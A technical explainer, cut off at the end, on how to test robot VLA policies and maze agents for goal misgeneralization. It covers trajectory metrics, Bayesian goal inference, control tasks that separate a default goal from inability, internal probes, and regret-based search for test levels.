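On the grid, each direct reference path has five points, including the start. Counting distance in moves, the agent's path has a DTW of 21 from the direct path to the new goal and 29 from the direct path to the familiar one. With d_th set to two squares, the nDTW scores are 0.12 and 0.06. The path as a whole is closer to the new goal's reference, so comparing only whole paths would miss the detour. But the agent's first three moves match the start of the familiar path exactly, with a DTW of 0, compared with 12 for the equally long start of the path to the new goal. Comparing the path in pieces is therefore better. For a robot arm, it is convenient to divide the path where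 the gripper closes or opens.

Ilharco and colleagues tested nDTW against human judgment by asking people to rank sets of five paths by which they would prefer a robot to take if they had told it to follow a given path. nDTW matched people's rankings more closely than the distance from the path's end to the goal in 254 sets, and less closely in 9. It also did better than an earlier measure of path coverage, by 162 sets to 46. The earlier measure ignores order, so an agent that visits the right places in the wrong order can still get a perfect score.

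The same work introduced SDTW, which equals nDTW for successful episodes and zero for failed ones. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) still includes both among its metrics. SDTW is useful for ranking navigation agents but a poor choice here because it ignores the paths taken in failed episodes, which may contain the clearest detours.

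*DERAIL* uses a simpler distance that a tester can plot throughout an episode. For each training task i, it pools the gripper positions from all demonstrations into a set D_i. At each step t, it averages the distances from the gripper's position p_t to the K nearest positions in that set:

d_i(p_t) = (1/K) Σ_{p∈KNN(p_t, D_i)} ‖p_t − p‖.

A falling curve for the bowl task shows that the arm is getting closer to places it passed through when moving the bowl. But the distance does not depend on the direction of travel, so a single low value could come from an arm approaching the bowl or leaving it.

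### Maps of where the gripper closes

In pick-and-place tasks, the tester can start by recording where the gripper first closes in each of about 50 episodes, which is easier to record. The tester can then plot these points on separate maps for the familiar, new and empty instructions, and count the points near each object.

*When Vision Overrides Language* includes heatmaps like these for π0.5. Grasps spread over both objects under new instructions, but mostly returned to the area around the familiar object when the instruction was empty. The empty-instruction map is a useful baseline because the difference between it and the new-instruction map shows how far the instruction moved the grasps.

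Testers should look at the individual marks rather than their average. If the robot takes the cup half the time and the bowl half the time, the average mark lies between them, where the gripper may never have closed. Marks that cluster between the objects would suggest a different behavior, such as a blend of two movements.

A grasp map doesn't show the arm's path before the grasp. If the arm heads for the bowl, turns back and takes the cup, the map shows only a mark at the cup. It can therefore reveal when the robot grasped the wrong object, but not when it started toward the wrong object and corrected itself. It also can't be used for tasks without a grasp, such as pressing a button.

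### Inferring the goal from the actions

Another approach treats the goal as unknown and asks which goal would make the observed actions most likely. Researchers call this *inverse planning*. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) gives the rule for a single action, which is Bayes' rule: the probability of a goal given an action is proportional to the probability of the action given the goal, times the prior probability of the goal. For a whole path τ, the action probabilities multiply:

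p(g | τ) ∝ p(g) Π_t π_g(a_t | s_t),

where π_g is a model of how an agent pursuing goal g would act. The method takes four steps.

1. List the possible goals, including the given goal and the suspected default.
2. Give each a prior probability, such as an equal share.
3. Choose a model π_g for each goal.
4. After every action, multiply each goal's probability by π_g(a_t | s_t), and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.

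Suppose the agent in the grid makes a move that shortens its route to the goal with probability 0.8 and some other move with probability 0.2. Moves that are equally good or equally bad split their probability evenly. The first move north then has a probability of 0.8 under the familiar goal and 0.2/3 under the new one, so it favors the familiar goal by a factor of 12. The next two moves north each favor it by a factor of 8, which brings the odds to 768 to 1 for the familiar goal. The first move east favors the new goal by a factor of 6, the other three moves east by a factor of 4 each, and the three moves south by a factor of 8 each. The final odds are 256 to 1 for the new goal.

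| Move | Direction | Probability of familiar goal, if the goal never changes | Probability of familiar goal, if it may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | North | 92% | 92% |
| 2 | North | 99.0% | 98% |
| 3 | North | 99.9% | 98% |
| 4 | East | 99.2% | 57% |
| 5 | East | 97% | 24% |
| 6 | East | 89% | 9% |
| 7 | East | 67% | 5% |
| 8 | South | 20% | 2% |
| 9 | South | 3% | 2% |
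| 10 | South | 0.4% | 2% |

The agent corrects its course at move 4, but in the middle column the familiar goal remains the more likely one until move 8, because this calculation assumes a single goal for the whole path and the early moves still count. The last column allows a 10% chance of switching goals between moves, and the familiar goal's probability falls below half at move 5. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses a similar allowance, but its chance of a switch falls as the episode goes on. The final probability doesn't reveal the detour in either column, so a tester should report the whole curve.

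The result also depends on how competent the model assumes the agent to be. Write ε for the chance of a move that doesn't shorten the route, which was 0.2 above. Orseau and colleagues treat ε as unknown and average over all values from 0 to 1. For a path with m good moves and n others, this replaces the factor (1 − ε)^m ε^n with

∫₀¹ (1 − ε)^m ε^n dε = m! n! / (m + n + 1)!.

Of the agent's ten moves on the grid, seven were good for the new goal and three were good for the familiar one. The formula gives the same value for both goals. The factors for splitting probability among equally good or bad moves also happen to match, so the final odds are exactly even. Averaging over every ε includes agents that nearly always move away from their own goals, and such an agent explains this path as well as a mostly competent one. A tester can avoid this by estimating ε from runs on trained goals, where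 the agent's goal is clear.

A robot arm needs a more elaborate π_g, such as a model fitted to demonstrations of each goal. Querying the robot's own policy with the instruction for each goal works only where the instruction changes the action. In some of the states that *DERAIL* examined, π0.5 produced nearly the same action under four different instructions, so no action there could favor one goal over another. A fitted model avoids this problem, but its small errors compound over hundreds of steps, so a probability near 100% may reflect the number of steps more than the strength of the evidence.

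### Checking that the agent has a goal at all

The probabilities must add up to 1 over the listed goals, so even a robot that moves at random will appear to favor one of them. Orseau and colleagues address this by comparing two explanations of the robot's behavior. The robot may be an *agent*, which acts to reach some goal, or a *device*, which follows a fixed rule that maps observations to actions. Langosco and colleagues used this comparison to define goal misgeneralization precisely and tested it on a 20 × 20 grid.

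They first calculated the probability of a path for an agent seeking each accessible square, averaging over ε and then over the squares, to get p_agt(τ). Their devices chose each move from the type of square they were facing, such as a wall or an empty square. Averaging over all such rules gave p_dev(τ). With equal prior odds,

p(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ)).

The table gives the results for four kinds of path. A smaller negative logarithm means a more probable path.

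| Path | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct to the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Direct to the old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random moves until it meets a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Direct to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The comparison clearly separates the lost agent from the competent ones, but not the agent that goes to the old position from the one that finds the goal, since both move purposefully. To distinguish those two, the tester needs the probability of each goal or a check of whether the path reached the right one.

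The cases in this demonstration are easy because Langosco and colleagues scripted the paths instead of taking them from trained networks. They also warn that a useful prior over goals is hard to choose and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in large environments. A robot test makes the choice of goals more manageable, because the tester can restrict the list to the given goal and the scene's training goals. Choosing the devices is harder, since almost any arm movement follows from some rule.

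### What people saw in 381 robot episodes

People can also classify paths by watching them. Chen and colleagues changed the instruction or moved objects in 381 episodes, and an annotator compared each video with the original task, the requested behavior and the other training tasks. π0.5 repeated the original task in 200 episodes, carried out another training task in 59, and combined familiar segments in 5. These are the 69% of episodes in which it followed familiar behavior. It did what was required, or came close, in 101 episodes (27%) and moved incoherently in 16 (4%).

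On the same scenes and instructions, GR00T N1.7's behavior was 73% familiar, 14% requested and 13% incoherent. The table breaks down both results by suite, with percentages in the same order.

| Suite | Episodes per model | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 120 | 51.7 / 42.5 / 5.8 | 54.2 / 33.3 / 12.5 |
| Object | 69 | 58.0 / 40.6 / 1.4 | 84.1 / 15.9 / 0.0 |
| Goal | 120 | 82.5 / 12.5 / 5.0 | 71.7 / 0.8 / 27.5 |
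| Long | 72 | 87.5 / 9.7 / 2.8 | 97.2 / 0.0 / 2.8 |

The two models have similar overall rates of familiar behavior but fail differently on Goal. GR00T moved incoherently in more than a quarter of those episodes, which looks more like a lack of skill than a return to familiar behavior.

The 27% for π0.5 overstates how well it pursued new goals, because 72 of its 101 correct or nearly correct episodes came from the 10 cm shifts and the reworded locations, which familiar behavior can satisfy. In the other 291 episodes, it was correct or nearly correct in only 29, or 10%. All these percentages also depend on how many episodes of each kind the researchers ran, so they don't estimate how often the robot would fall back on familiar behavior in ordinary use.

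When the researchers changed only the verb in a Goal instruction, π0.5 repeated the original task in 27 of 33 episodes. When they changed several parts at once, it repeated the original task in 7 of 30 episodes and carried out another training task in 21. A tester who compared each path only with the original task would have missed most of the familiar behavior in the second group.

To check the labels, a second annotator independently labeled 117 of the π0.5 episodes. The two annotators agreed 91% of the time on whether the behavior was familiar. Some agreement would occur by chance, and Cohen's κ corrects for this:

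κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Here κ was 0.78, with a 95% interval of 0.64 to 0.89, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 58% agreement. For the seven detailed labels, which separated clear from approximate matches, κ fell to 0.61. The broad division into familiar and requested behavior is therefore more reliable than the finer ones. But the annotators needed to know what the robot should have done, and that knowledge could have biased both of them in the same direction.

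An automatic comparison mostly supports the labels. Chen and colleagues took the 99 Goal episodes labeled as the original task or another training task and used DTW on the gripper and object positions to find the nearest demonstration for each. In 87 episodes (88%), the nearest demonstration came from the task the annotator named. A simpler distance, based on the gripper's path and whether the gripper was open, agreed with the annotator in 83.

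This check tests which familiar task the robot carried out, but not whether its behavior was familiar. Every reference path came from a training task, so even a robot that did exactly as asked would be matched to a familiar task. When Chen and colleagues applied the simpler distance to 117 Goal episodes of every kind, it assigned 59 to the original task, while the annotator assigned 52. Adding reference paths for the requested goals would make the automatic check fairer.

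### Ruling out innocent detours

An agent may pass its familiar goal without falling back on it. The direct route to the new goal may be blocked, the routes to the two goals may overlap, or the agent may be exploring. Each possibility needs its own control run.

| Innocent cause | Control run | Result that favors a default |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | Have a scripted solver find the shortest feasible path to the new goal | The solver's path stays well away from the familiar target |
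| Shared route | Move the familiar target to the other side of the starting position | The detour changes sides too |
| Exploration | Put a neutral object as far away as the familiar target, on the opposite side | The agent turns toward the familiar target much more often |

Extra path length should also be measured against the solver's path rather than a straight line. If a wall makes the shortest possible path eight moves long, a ten-move path has an extra length of two.

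Sometimes the tester has to discard episodes because the routes to the two goals overlap. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, but this figure excludes mazes where the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem. Counting those crossings as choices of the red line would have made the agent's preference for yellow look weaker than it was. Goal inference can keep these episodes, as long as both models π_g account for the obstacles, because actions that are equally likely under either goal leave the odds unchanged.

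A detour can also be a necessary stop or a planning mistake. *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action* (2015) considers agents that pursue a series of subgoals on the way to a destination, such as picking up a parcel before driving home. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) describe an agent that heads for a blue gem, then turns back for a key it needs to open a door. An observer who assumed perfect planning could mistake this for a change of goal. The researchers instead assume that the agent plans part of the way, acts, and then plans again, and their model identifies the blue gem as the goal by the end. A VLA doesn't necessarily plan like this, so a robot tester would do better to choose tasks that need no stops along the way.

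Removing the familiar target is another useful control. *When Vision Overrides Language* tested this in the Spatial scenes of LIBERO-CF. Averaged over OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5, removal raised contact with the named object from 39.0% to 64.4% of episodes and task success from 20.0% to 40.0%. But OpenVLA-OFT still touched the named object in only 31.9% of episodes, so it usually failed to follow the instruction even without the familiar target present.

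Removing the familiar target takes away its pull, but it also clears space on the table and leaves fewer objects to confuse. To keep the table equally crowded, the tester can replace the target with a neutral object of the same size. If the detours stop, the robot was responding to the familiar object itself. If the arm still goes to that spot first, it may be returning to a remembered place, which the tester can check by moving the neutral object and leaving the spot empty.

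## Telling default-goal collapse from inability

Suppose a robot is told to put the cup on the plate but puts the bowl there instead. To call this default-goal collapse, the tester has to show that the robot competently pursued another goal and that it could have done what it was told. The tester can show the first with goal-confusion tables and trajectories. The second is harder to show because the most direct evidence would be the robot putting the cup on the plate, which it didn't do.

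The tester therefore needs a *control task*, which requires the same perception and movement as the held-out goal but removes the conflict with the familiar one. For example, the tester can ask for the cup on the plate with no bowl on the table. A scripted solver can't replace this control, because it shows only that the task is physically possible.

### A decision table

The table crosses the control task with the *conflict task*, in which the default goal and the held-out goal are both achievable and the agent is instructed to pursue the held-out one.

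| Behavior on the conflict task | Robot passes the control | Robot fails the control |
|---|---|---|
| Achieves the held-out goal | Faithful pursuit | The control was harder than the goal and needs replacing |
| Goes for the named target but doesn't finish | Faithful pursuit, with a difficulty specific to this scene, such as clutter | Faithful pursuit and inability |
| Achieves the default goal | Default-goal collapse | Undecided |
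| Achieves nothing and goes for nothing in particular | Probably confusion caused by the scene or the instruction | Inability |

The undecided cell contains robots that take the bowl and can't handle the cup. Such a robot might still take the bowl if it could handle the cup, but the tester can't find out until someone teaches the robot to do so.

Few robots pass or fail a control every time. If a robot succeeds in a share c of control episodes and a share s of conflict episodes, its failures on the conflict task split into two parts:

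1 − s = (c − s) + (1 − c).

The conflict accounts for c − s, and 1 − c remains without it.

Successes on the conflict task also count as evidence of competence. In one real-robot scene from *When Vision Overrides Language*, π0.5 had to pick up a Rubik's Cube that was absent from its fine-tuning data. It succeeded in five of ten trials, so it could evidently recognize and grip the cube. In four of the five failures, it fell back on the familiar behavior. Separate controls matter most when the robot never achieves the held-out goal.

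### Removing the familiar object

In their most direct control, the same researchers removed the familiar object from the Spatial scenes of LIBERO-CF, which doubled average success. The table splits each model's failures using the formula above, and divides the failures that remained after the removal by whether the gripper touched the named object. All figures are percentages of episodes.

| Model | Failures with the familiar object present | Gone after its removal | Remaining, named object never touched | Remaining, touched but not finished |
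|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.9 | 13.3 | 68.1 | 17.5 |
| π0 | 65.6 | 16.7 | 7.3 | 41.6 |
| π0.5 | 75.6 | 30.0 | 31.5 | 14.1 |

π0.5's success rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, so about 30 of its 75.6 missing points trace to the familiar object. That is good evidence of a default, but it explains less than half of the failures. π0 has a different problem. Without the familiar object, it touched the named one in 92.7% of episodes and finished the task in only 51.1%, so most of its remaining failures look like a lack of skill. For OpenVLA-OFT, most of the remaining failures came before any contact with the named object, so they could reflect poor recognition or a remembered movement.

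Removing the object also simplifies the scene, so success might have risen whichever object the researchers removed. It makes the scene look less like training too, which could lower success and hide part of the effect.

Removing a neutral object for comparison deals with both problems. It should be about the same size as the familiar object, about as close to the arm's path, and never a target in training. Suppose a robot succeeds in 24% of episodes with everything on the table, 54% without the familiar object and 32% without the neutral one. Clearing space accounts for 8 of the 30 percentage points gained by removing the familiar object, and the other 22 are specific to that object. If removing the neutral object also raised success to 54%, the improvement would not be evidence that the robot defaults to the familiar object.

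### Gripping the target is not the same as finding it

A robot needs to recognize the named object, locate it and grip it, but a control may test only one of these skills. Assuming that a robot that passes such a control has all three is a common way to overrate its competence.

In the target-replacement test by Jiang and colleagues, each named grocery item was a training target in some other scene. π0.5 succeeds in 98.2% of the original Object tasks, so it can grip a milk carton and drop it in the basket. But a robot that reached for the place where it remembered the milk would score just as well, so this score doesn't show that π0.5 can find the milk somewhere else.

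The 10 cm shifts by Chen and colleagues show more, because π0.5 needed vision to follow the shifted target. But when they combined a shift with a swap, it tracked the wrong object just as smoothly. Its success on the shifts therefore doesn't show that it could identify the milk, since it could have followed whatever stood near the usual place.

One way to test recognition is to look only at the episodes in which the robot did *not* take the familiar object. If it can't tell the others apart, it should choose among them no better than chance. *When Vision Overrides Language* includes a scene with three identical white cups that allows this check. In the five trials when π0.5 didn't fall back on the middle cup, it went to the correct side every time, which would happen by chance only 1 time in 32. It also picked up the right-hand cup in all three attempts. So it could apparently tell "left"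 from "right" to some extent, and the 15 errors look like default-goal collapse, though five trials is a small sample.

In Jiang and colleagues' simulated test, π0.5 rarely went to anything other than the original item, but when it did, it almost always chose the right one of five alternatives. This is also evidence that it recognized the named items, but it is weaker than it looks because some of them may have been where the robot had learned to find them.

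The same check can also rule out default-goal collapse. The table compares the cups with three drink cans of identical shape, counting only trials with the two less familiar instructions.

| Scene | Trials | Named object picked up | Went to named object but failed to pick it up | Went to familiar object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three cups | 20 | 4 | 1 | 15 |
| Three cans | 20 | 12 | 7 | 1 |

Nearly all the can failures are fumbles. π0.5 also fumbled the familiar Coke can in two of ten trials, so it had some difficulty gripping cans in general. A tester who saw only the success rates, 20% with the cups and 60% with the cans, might have concluded that the robot had the same problem in both scenes and that it was worse with the cups.

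### Teaching the goal with one or two demonstrations

Shah and colleagues count an agent as capable of a task if it can do the task well after a little tuning. An experiment in *When Vision Overrides Language* comes close to testing this by varying the number of demonstrations of the less familiar tasks. The table shows π0.5's successes out of ten.

| Task | No demonstrations | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
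| Put the cup on the plate | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Put the cup in the basket | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Take the left cup | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Take the right cup | 0 | 3 | 2 |

Two demonstrations are very few for learning to place a cup in a basket from scratch, so the robot probably had most of the skill already. By this measure, it was capable of the task even though it scored zero without demonstrations. The cup results are less clear. Scores for the left and right cups improved little, even though those cups are no harder to grip than the middle one. A strong default could cause this, but so could a poor understanding of the words "left" and "right", and only the five correct choices above favor the default.

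The extra demonstrations teach the movement and also show the robot that this scene can have another goal. This matters less than it might seem for a competence control, because the robot needed very little extra training to succeed either way. But the tester has to fine-tune a copy of the policy, because a goal is no longer held out for a robot that has seen it demonstrated.

### Helping the arm reach the target

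One way to control for inability without changing a policy's weights is to help it with part of the task. In *Ground, Guide, Act*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) divided pick-and-place tasks into four stages: reaching the object, grasping and lifting it, carrying it, and lowering it into place. An ordinary controller that knew the objects' true positions performed some stages, and the VLA performed the rest. They tested four policies on altered tasks in which objects had changed places or the instruction named a new target, with 390 episodes per setting.

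When the controller moved π0.5's open gripper above the correct object, the robot lifted that object in 93.1% of episodes with exchanged objects, up from 42.3%, and in 91.5% of episodes with new targets, up from 40.0%. The other policies improved similarly. A weak grip therefore can't explain most of π0.5's failures to lift the right object.

This improvement doesn't prove that the robot could have followed the instruction. With the gripper already above the milk, a robot that ignores its instruction will probably grasp the milk too, since nothing else is as close. The controller also both chooses the object and travels to it, so the help would produce the same improvement if the robot could identify the right object but couldn't plan a path to an unfamiliar place.

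A tester can separate default-goal collapse from inability by giving the robot less help. The controller could move the gripper to a point halfway between the named object and the familiar one, so that both need a short, similar movement. If the robot then goes to the familiar object, it has made the wrong choice, and difficulty with travel would not easily explain the error. The controller could also place the gripper above the named object with the familiar one nearby. If the arm then leaves the named milk to fetch the familiar ketchup, the evidence for a default is stronger.

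The later stages show how one episode can have several causes of failure. With exchanged objects and help only in reaching, π0.5 lifted the correct object in 93.1% of episodes but completed the task in only 42.3%. When the controller also did the carrying, success rose to 68.5%. In many of the episodes that succeeded only with this extra help, the robot must have been holding the object firmly enough, so its trouble was probably where to take the object or how to get there. Help with lowering added only 3 more points. For new targets, the success rate was 77.7% with help in reaching and carrying, and 86.9% with help in all three stages.

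Zheng and colleagues' numbers support their conclusion that the policies' local skills remain largely usable, and that the main obstacles are picking the right target and getting to the right place. But a robot can fail to get to the right place either because it carries the milk to a remembered destination or because it can't reach a new one, so a tester looking for defaults should also record where the object ended up.

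### Scoring the agent on its suspected goal

In simulated games, the tester can calculate what the agent would have earned if the suspected default had been its real goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did this for their maze agents, which earned low returns when the cheese was away from its usual place. They wanted to rule out that the agents had simply become incompetent, so they made two further measurements:

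- the return under the true goal in ordinary levels, where both goals call for the same behavior,
- the return under the proxy goal in distinguishing levels.

They never used the proxy reward, which pays the mouse for reaching the corner or the dish, in training.

Agents trained on few distinguishing levels scored well on both measurements and badly on the true goal in distinguishing levels. An agent that couldn't navigate the maze would have scored badly on the proxy goal too. The dish maze gives a cleaner result than the corner maze because the episode ends as soon as the mouse reaches either the dish or the cheese, so it can't collect both when they are apart. In the corner maze, a mouse can visit the corner and then go on to the cheese.

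The measurement in ordinary levels also revealed a real case of inability. In a third game, the mouse collects keys and uses them to open chests. Agents trained only on levels with many keys and few chests didn't earn high returns when keys were scarce and chests plentiful. The researchers couldn't define a neat proxy reward for this game, so they counted how many keys the mouse carried. The distinguishing levels have only three chests, so carrying more than three keys suggests that the mouse collects keys for their own sake.

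A high proxy return shows that the agent can still pursue some goal in the new setting. The more similar the proxy and true goals are, the stronger the evidence that it could also pursue the true one. In the mazes this evidence is strong, because walking to a corner and walking to cheese take the same navigation skill. However, a mouse that never encountered cheese outside the corner had no reason to learn to spot it elsewhere. For a robot arm, the equivalent of the proxy return is the default-goal rate. OpenVLA-OFT's rate of 78.6% on LIBERO-CF shows that its arm works in those scenes, but not that it could have gripped the object in the instruction.

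### Evidence from inside the policy

An agent's behavior does not always show whether it fell back on a default goal or was unable to pursue the new one, so researchers have also examined the networks' internals. The results help, but some are much weaker evidence than they appear.

Jiang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the requested object from the policy's internal states, averaged over the words of the instruction. They used 60 combinations of ten scenes and six requested objects. The classifier was almost perfect for π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, before and after fine-tuning, even though the fine-tuned policies seldom went to the requested object.

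This rules out one kind of inability, in which the policy has lost the object's name entirely. It is a weak test, because the classifier reads the network at the positions where the word "milk" went in, so any network that doesn't erase the word will pass. Jiang and colleagues point out that the accuracy doesn't show that the policy uses the information, or that it connects the name to the right thing in the image. In one of their examples, they changed the requested item from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but the attention from the target's name stayed on the tomato sauce, and the robot grasped it both times. A classifier could read the new name perfectly even if the robot can't match that name to the right bottle.

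Zhang and colleagues tested that connection more directly. They measured how much attention went from the words for an object to each part of the camera image, then moved the object and measured again. In π0.5, the attention followed the object. When they moved a wine bottle, the share of attention on its new position rose from 0% to 30%, and over nine objects the attention on the moved object was 6.4 times the image average. In π0, attention on the moved object stayed near the image average.

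Both policies usually reached for the old place, but the causes may differ. π0.5 seems to locate the object but reach elsewhere, while π0 may not locate it at all. Zhang and colleagues' blocking experiment supports this. Blocking the direct route raised π0.5's reaches to the moved object from 29 to 64, but blocking either route in π0 produced no such reaches.

The rise from 29 to 64 is unusually good evidence of competence. Blocking a route removes information and doesn't train the policy, so the extra reaches must come from an ability it already had. The test is similar to removing the familiar object, except that it interferes inside the network. However, π0.5 still missed the moved object in 136 of the 200 episodes, which covered only five tasks, and the experiment doesn't show whether those misses came from a lack of skill or another shortcut. π0's result is weaker evidence of inability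 than π0.5's is of ability, because a policy may be able to use visual input through routes that weren't blocked.

Chen and colleagues looked at the choice of task instead. For 45 episodes in which π0.5 had responded to an altered instruction by carrying out a different training task, they compared its internal state with the states produced by the ten training instructions in the same scene. In 34 episodes, the closest match was the state for the task that the robot went on to perform. Comparing only the words of the instructions predicted the task in 22 episodes.

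They then replaced that state during an episode with one from another training task. π0.5's arm ended nearer to the other task's object in 109 of 200 episodes, compared with none when the state was left alone, and GR00T N1.7's did so in 121. Neither policy completed the original task after the replacement. Because changing one internal state changes where the arm goes, the wrong behavior is hard to explain as mere clumsiness.

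But neither policy completed the other task. The replacement state included the other scene's image in place of the current one, so the policy couldn't see the scene it was acting in, and its failure is weak evidence about skill. And since the robot had practiced both tasks, the experiment can't show that it could pursue a goal it had never practiced.

### Weak baselines and other causes

A weak score on the control doesn't always prevent a diagnosis. If a robot succeeds in a share c of control episodes and the conflict makes no difference, it will fail n conflict episodes in a row with probability (1 − c)ⁿ, assuming episodes are independent. With c = 44%, six straight failures are unlikely (3%). With c = 10%, it takes 29 straight failures for the probability to fall below 5%. So the tester can often show that the conflict task causes extra failures, but still has to find out why.

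SmolVLA belongs in the undecided cell because its failures could come from either default-goal collapse or inability. Its success rate fell from 44% to zero on Emukpere and colleagues' held-out pairings. When Zhang and colleagues requested a different object, it mostly went to the scene's usual place, which looks like a default. But it never reached an object that they had moved, so neither test shows that it could have found the right one.

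With no instruction, the agent tends to touch the stove in the LIBERO-Goal kitchen, which is even harder to classify. It may be trying to turn on the stove and failing, or its arm may just drift that way. The tester could start it from the same states and tell it to turn on the stove. If it usually succeeds, lack of skill probably doesn't explain why it only touched the stove before, and drift becomes more likely. If it usually fails, the touches could well be failed attempts at a default goal.

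Planning agents can also fail because they generate impossible intermediate targets for themselves and try to reach them. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that most of the agents studied treated such targets as reachable, which led to erratic behavior. Such an agent could fail to reach the given goal even if it had the necessary skill and no default goal. Testers should therefore log a planning agent's intermediate targets and check whether they are reachable before concluding that the agent fell back on a familiar goal. Zhao trained a separate evaluator to reject impossible targets, which improved several kinds of planning agents.

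## Searching for goals and environments that expose the default

A robot may follow every instruction a tester thinks of and still fall back on the bowl in an untested situation, such as when the cup stands behind it. Random tests can easily miss such a case. If one random episode in 1,000 exposes the default, a test of 500 episodes has a 61% chance of missing it, and the tester needs about 3,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

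A search uses the results so far to choose the next episode. It can change the goal (the spoon instead of the cup), the layout (the cup moved behind the bowl) or the wording. Changing the goal or layout can create a conflict between the given goal and the default, while rewording can expose a default only where the two already differ.

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) showed that a search can find an agent's failures in far fewer episodes than random testing. They tested reinforcement-learning agents that controlled a simulated car or a simulated humanoid. The finished agents failed too rarely to train a failure predictor, so the researchers trained one on the failures of earlier, weaker versions. Their search then drew many starting conditions at random and ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted chance of failure. For the median humanoid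 agent, random testing needed about 110,000 episodes to find a failure and the search needed 33. For the median driving agent, the figures were 1,000 and 5.

These tests counted a failure only when the humanoid fell or the car hit a wall, so they did not check for wrong goals. A tester could adapt the method by training a predictor on how often earlier checkpoints completed the default goal. This works only if the finished agent falls back on the default goal in situations similar to those where the earlier checkpoints did.

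### Regret and plain failure

A search needs a score to maximize. If that score is the failure rate, the search will favor impossible episodes, where agents fail most often. For example, if the cup is out of reach, every robot fails to put it on the plate.

*Regret* avoids this problem by comparing the agent with the best possible policy. In the notation used earlier for the maze games, the expected regret of policy π in level θ under the true goal R is

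G^R(π; θ) = max_π′ V^R(π′; θ) − V^R(π; θ).

If the cup is out of reach, the best achievable return and the robot's return are both 0, so the regret is 0. If the cup is within reach but the robot moves the bowl instead, the best achievable return is 1 and the robot's return is 0, so the regret is 1. Maximizing regret therefore favors episodes that a better agent could have solved.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried the other score, training mice in the corner maze against an adversary that chose levels where the mouse earned the least. In most runs, around 80% of the levels the adversary collected were unsolvable because walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, compared with about 18% of ordinary training levels. The mice rarely earned a reward and did not become competent even in ordinary mazes.

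To calculate regret, the tester has to know the best achievable return. In a small maze, a program can compute it exactly. For the game with keys and chests, the researchers' solver compared 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests. Their alternative was the highest return the agent had ever earned in that level. This needs no solver, but it can miss the defaults the tester is looking for. If the mouse has gone to the corner every time, its best return so far is 0, so its estimated regret is also 0, and the search discards the level even though it clearly shows the default.

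### What minimizing the worst regret guarantees

Regret can also guide training. *Minimax expected regret* means choosing the policy whose regret is lowest on the levels that are worst for it. With Λ for a distribution over levels, a policy π meets this standard to within ε if

max_Λ G^R(π; Λ) ≤ min_π′ max_Λ G^R(π′; Λ) + ε.

Theorem 2 of Abdel Sadek and colleagues states that every such policy also does well after deployment:

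V^R(π; Λ_deploy) ≥ max_π′ V^R(π′; Λ_deploy) − ε.

The proof has three steps.

1. The policy can see which level it is in, so some policy acts optimally in every level. Its regret is zero everywhere, which makes the minimum on the right of the first formula zero.
2. The worst regret of π is therefore at most ε.
3. An average over levels cannot exceed the worst case, so the average regret of π after deployment is also at most ε.

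Under Theorem 1, a policy with an average loss of at most 0.03 in training can lose more than 0.72 after deployment. If instead the policy's worst regret is at most 0.03, its loss after deployment is also at most 0.03, no matter how common distinguishing levels become.

The guarantee depends on demanding assumptions. The adversary must be able to use every level that can occur after deployment, and the reward must be correct in all of them. The adversary must also find the worst levels, although the bound weakens only gradually if the levels it finds are close to the worst. If the agent cannot see everything that matters, even the best policy may have some regret, so the bound must allow for it.

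### How well regret-based training worked in the mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in their three maze games. They compared *domain randomization*, the ordinary training on random mixtures of levels described earlier, with two methods that search for high-regret levels. *Robust prioritized level replay* (PLR⊥) keeps a store of 4,096 high-regret levels and trains the agent on them. *ACCEL* does the same but also randomly edits stored levels, such as by adding a wall. The researchers ran both methods with exact regret from the solver and with regret estimated from the agent's best past return.

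The share of distinguishing levels in the underlying training mixture, α, ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. Every agent then faced 256 distinguishing levels.

| Training method | Where misgeneralization persisted |
|---|---|
| Domain randomization | Until α reached about 10% in the corner and keys games and 1% in the dish game |
| PLR⊥ | When distinguishing levels were very rare, especially with estimated regret |
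| ACCEL, estimated regret | When distinguishing levels were very rare, and in the keys game it did worse than domain randomization |
| ACCEL, exact regret | Only when the mixture had no distinguishing levels |

In the corner game, all the regret-based methods generalized correctly at α = 1%, where domain randomization failed. They succeeded mainly because they gave the agent distinguishing levels far more often than the mixture did. In the dish game, domain randomization gradually overcame the problem at α = 0.1% when training was extended beyond 200 million steps, but at lower values of α even 1.5 billion steps were not enough to match most of the regret-based methods.

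In the keys game, a poor regret estimate led ACCEL to search in the wrong direction. Distinguishing levels have few chests, so an agent seldom earns a high return by luck, and its best past return understates the highest possible return. ACCEL's greater freedom to edit levels seems to have made the problem worse.

These thresholds also depend on how conspicuous the wrong goal is. In the main dish experiments, the agent's input marked the dish in six channels and the cheese in only one. When the input marked each in one channel, even domain randomization was fairly robust at low values of α.

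### A search procedure for testers

An evaluator can use the same kind of search to test a finished agent without retraining it. The search has to score both regret and how often the agent completes its default goal, because a robot that drops the cup has as much regret as one that moves the bowl instead.

1. Propose a goal, a layout and a wording, with the default target in the scene.
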